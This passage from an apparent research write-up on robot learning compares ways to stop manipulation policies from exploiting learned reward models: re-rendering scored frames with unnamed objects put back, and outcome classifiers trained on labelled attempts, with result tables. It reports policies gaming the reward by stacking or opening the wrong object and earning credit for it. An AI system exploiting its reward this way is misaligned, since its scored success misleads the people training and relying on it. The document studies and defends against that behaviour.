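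On the drawer task, the new frames lowered the average score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61. On the stacking task, wrong-object stacks averaged .01 and correct stacks .55. Wrong-object failures now scored below the attempts they compete with, so the researchers' check before training predicted that these failures would not increase.

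They tested the prediction on the layout that had produced the worst results, with the decoy in the position Robometer favoured. The table gives the results of each training run on 128 attempts. It also includes a control in which the simulator rendered the unchanged final state again.

| Policy | Correct stacks | Wrong-object stacks | No stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 26 | 78 |
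| Other objects put back, run 1 | 106 | 0 | 22 |
| Other objects put back, run 2 | 102 | 0 | 26 |
| Other objects put back, run 3 | 106 | 0 | 22 |
| Rendered again, nothing put back, run 1 | 1 | 91 | 36 |
| Rendered again, nothing put back, run 2 | 1 | 88 | 39 |
| Rendered again, nothing put back, run 3 | 29 | 47 | 52 |

Success rose from 19% to 82%, and wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero. In the control, a second rendering alone left the exploit in place, so the improvement came from putting objects back.

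On the drawer task, three runs with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Both results almost match those from training on the ground truth. The control without the reset again increased wrong-object failures, from 72 to 133 of 512 attempts.

The benefit carried over to the physical arm, where policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. The difference is 13.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10 points. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%. The researchers tested the re-rendered policies after the others instead of alternating between them, so a change in conditions could have slightly affected the comparison.

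A simpler rule would give no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moves. Luo and colleagues tried this on the drawer task with a limit of 1 mm, and successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but 458 attempts now failed in other ways. The rule was too strict because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Putting the other drawers back removes the credit for moving them but keeps the credit for opening the right one.

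Re-rendering corrects for the wrong choice of object, but it does nothing about errors among the objects that the instruction names. Neither task could expose this gap. Suppose a robot has to put a red cube on a blue sphere held in a stand, and puts the sphere on the cube instead. The instruction names both objects, so both stay where they are, and the reward model scores the wrong relation just as it did before. By contrast, if the robot stacks a spare blue cube on a spare red sphere, the simulator puts both back and the attempt should score poorly.

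It also hides side effects. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the cube loses no reward, because the glass is upright again in the scored frames.

### A classifier trained on outcomes

Labelled attempts can replace the simulator's record during policy training. Luo and colleagues used them for a drawer classifier, which they combined with Robometer. The classifier is a simple logistic model that takes the average of the last five sets of image features and the change since the start of the attempt, so nearly all of its task-specific information comes from the labels.

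Of the 384 labelled attempts, 91 succeeded. Three quarters of all the attempts came from policies in earlier training runs, so they included failures that optimization tends to produce and that ordinary demonstrations would mostly lack.

On the drawer task, the classifier gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .05, below the overall average of .12. Over all 20,992 attempts in that study, including those of trained policies, the classifier had an AUROC of .86 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures, compared with .37 for Robometer. Training on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 percentage points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points, though that drop was within the margin of error.

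The stacking task needed more complex classifiers, which the researchers trained on either 456 or 2,536 labels. They used the larger set with LIV, the similarity model that had rewarded stacking a blue cube when the instruction named a red one. In four runs of an experiment that trained only a small selector, LIV alone led to 2 to 6 correct stacks in 64 attempts, compared with 50 to 63 for the classifier alone.

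A simulator can provide these labels with no extra work, but on a real robot people would have to watch the attempts. At 30 seconds per video (an invented figure), 384 labels would take a little over three hours and 2,536 would take about 21. A full training run on these tasks has 5,040 attempts, so the larger set is about half a run. A new task needs a new classifier, and probably new labels once the policy fails in ways the old labels didn't cover.

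### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| List of questions | A good parser and a vision-language model | Missing questions, lost references, wrong answers about relations |
| One whole-prompt question | A vision-language model | Any binding or relation that the model misjudges |
| Detector checks | A reliable detector and prompts that fit its rules | Unfamiliar-looking objects, actions, relations that boxes can't show |
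| Check of physical state | A simulator and conditions written for each task | Mistakes in the conditions |
| Re-rendered frames | A simulator and a list of the named objects | Wrong relations between named objects, damage to other objects |
| Outcome classifier | Hundreds or thousands of labels for each task | Failures missing from the labels |

For robots that train in simulation, a state check is the safest choice if somebody can write the success condition. Re-rendering is useful when the condition is hard to write but the named objects are easy to identify. In the drawer experiments, re-rendering only matched the ground truth, so its advantage is convenience.

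Image and video generators have no physical state to check, and their prompts vary too much for each to have its own classifier, so developers have to rely on questions and detectors. The question about the relation deserves the most attention because it may be the only one that an incorrect scene fails. Developers can test this question before training by giving the judge both members of a minimal pair and confirming that its answer changes.
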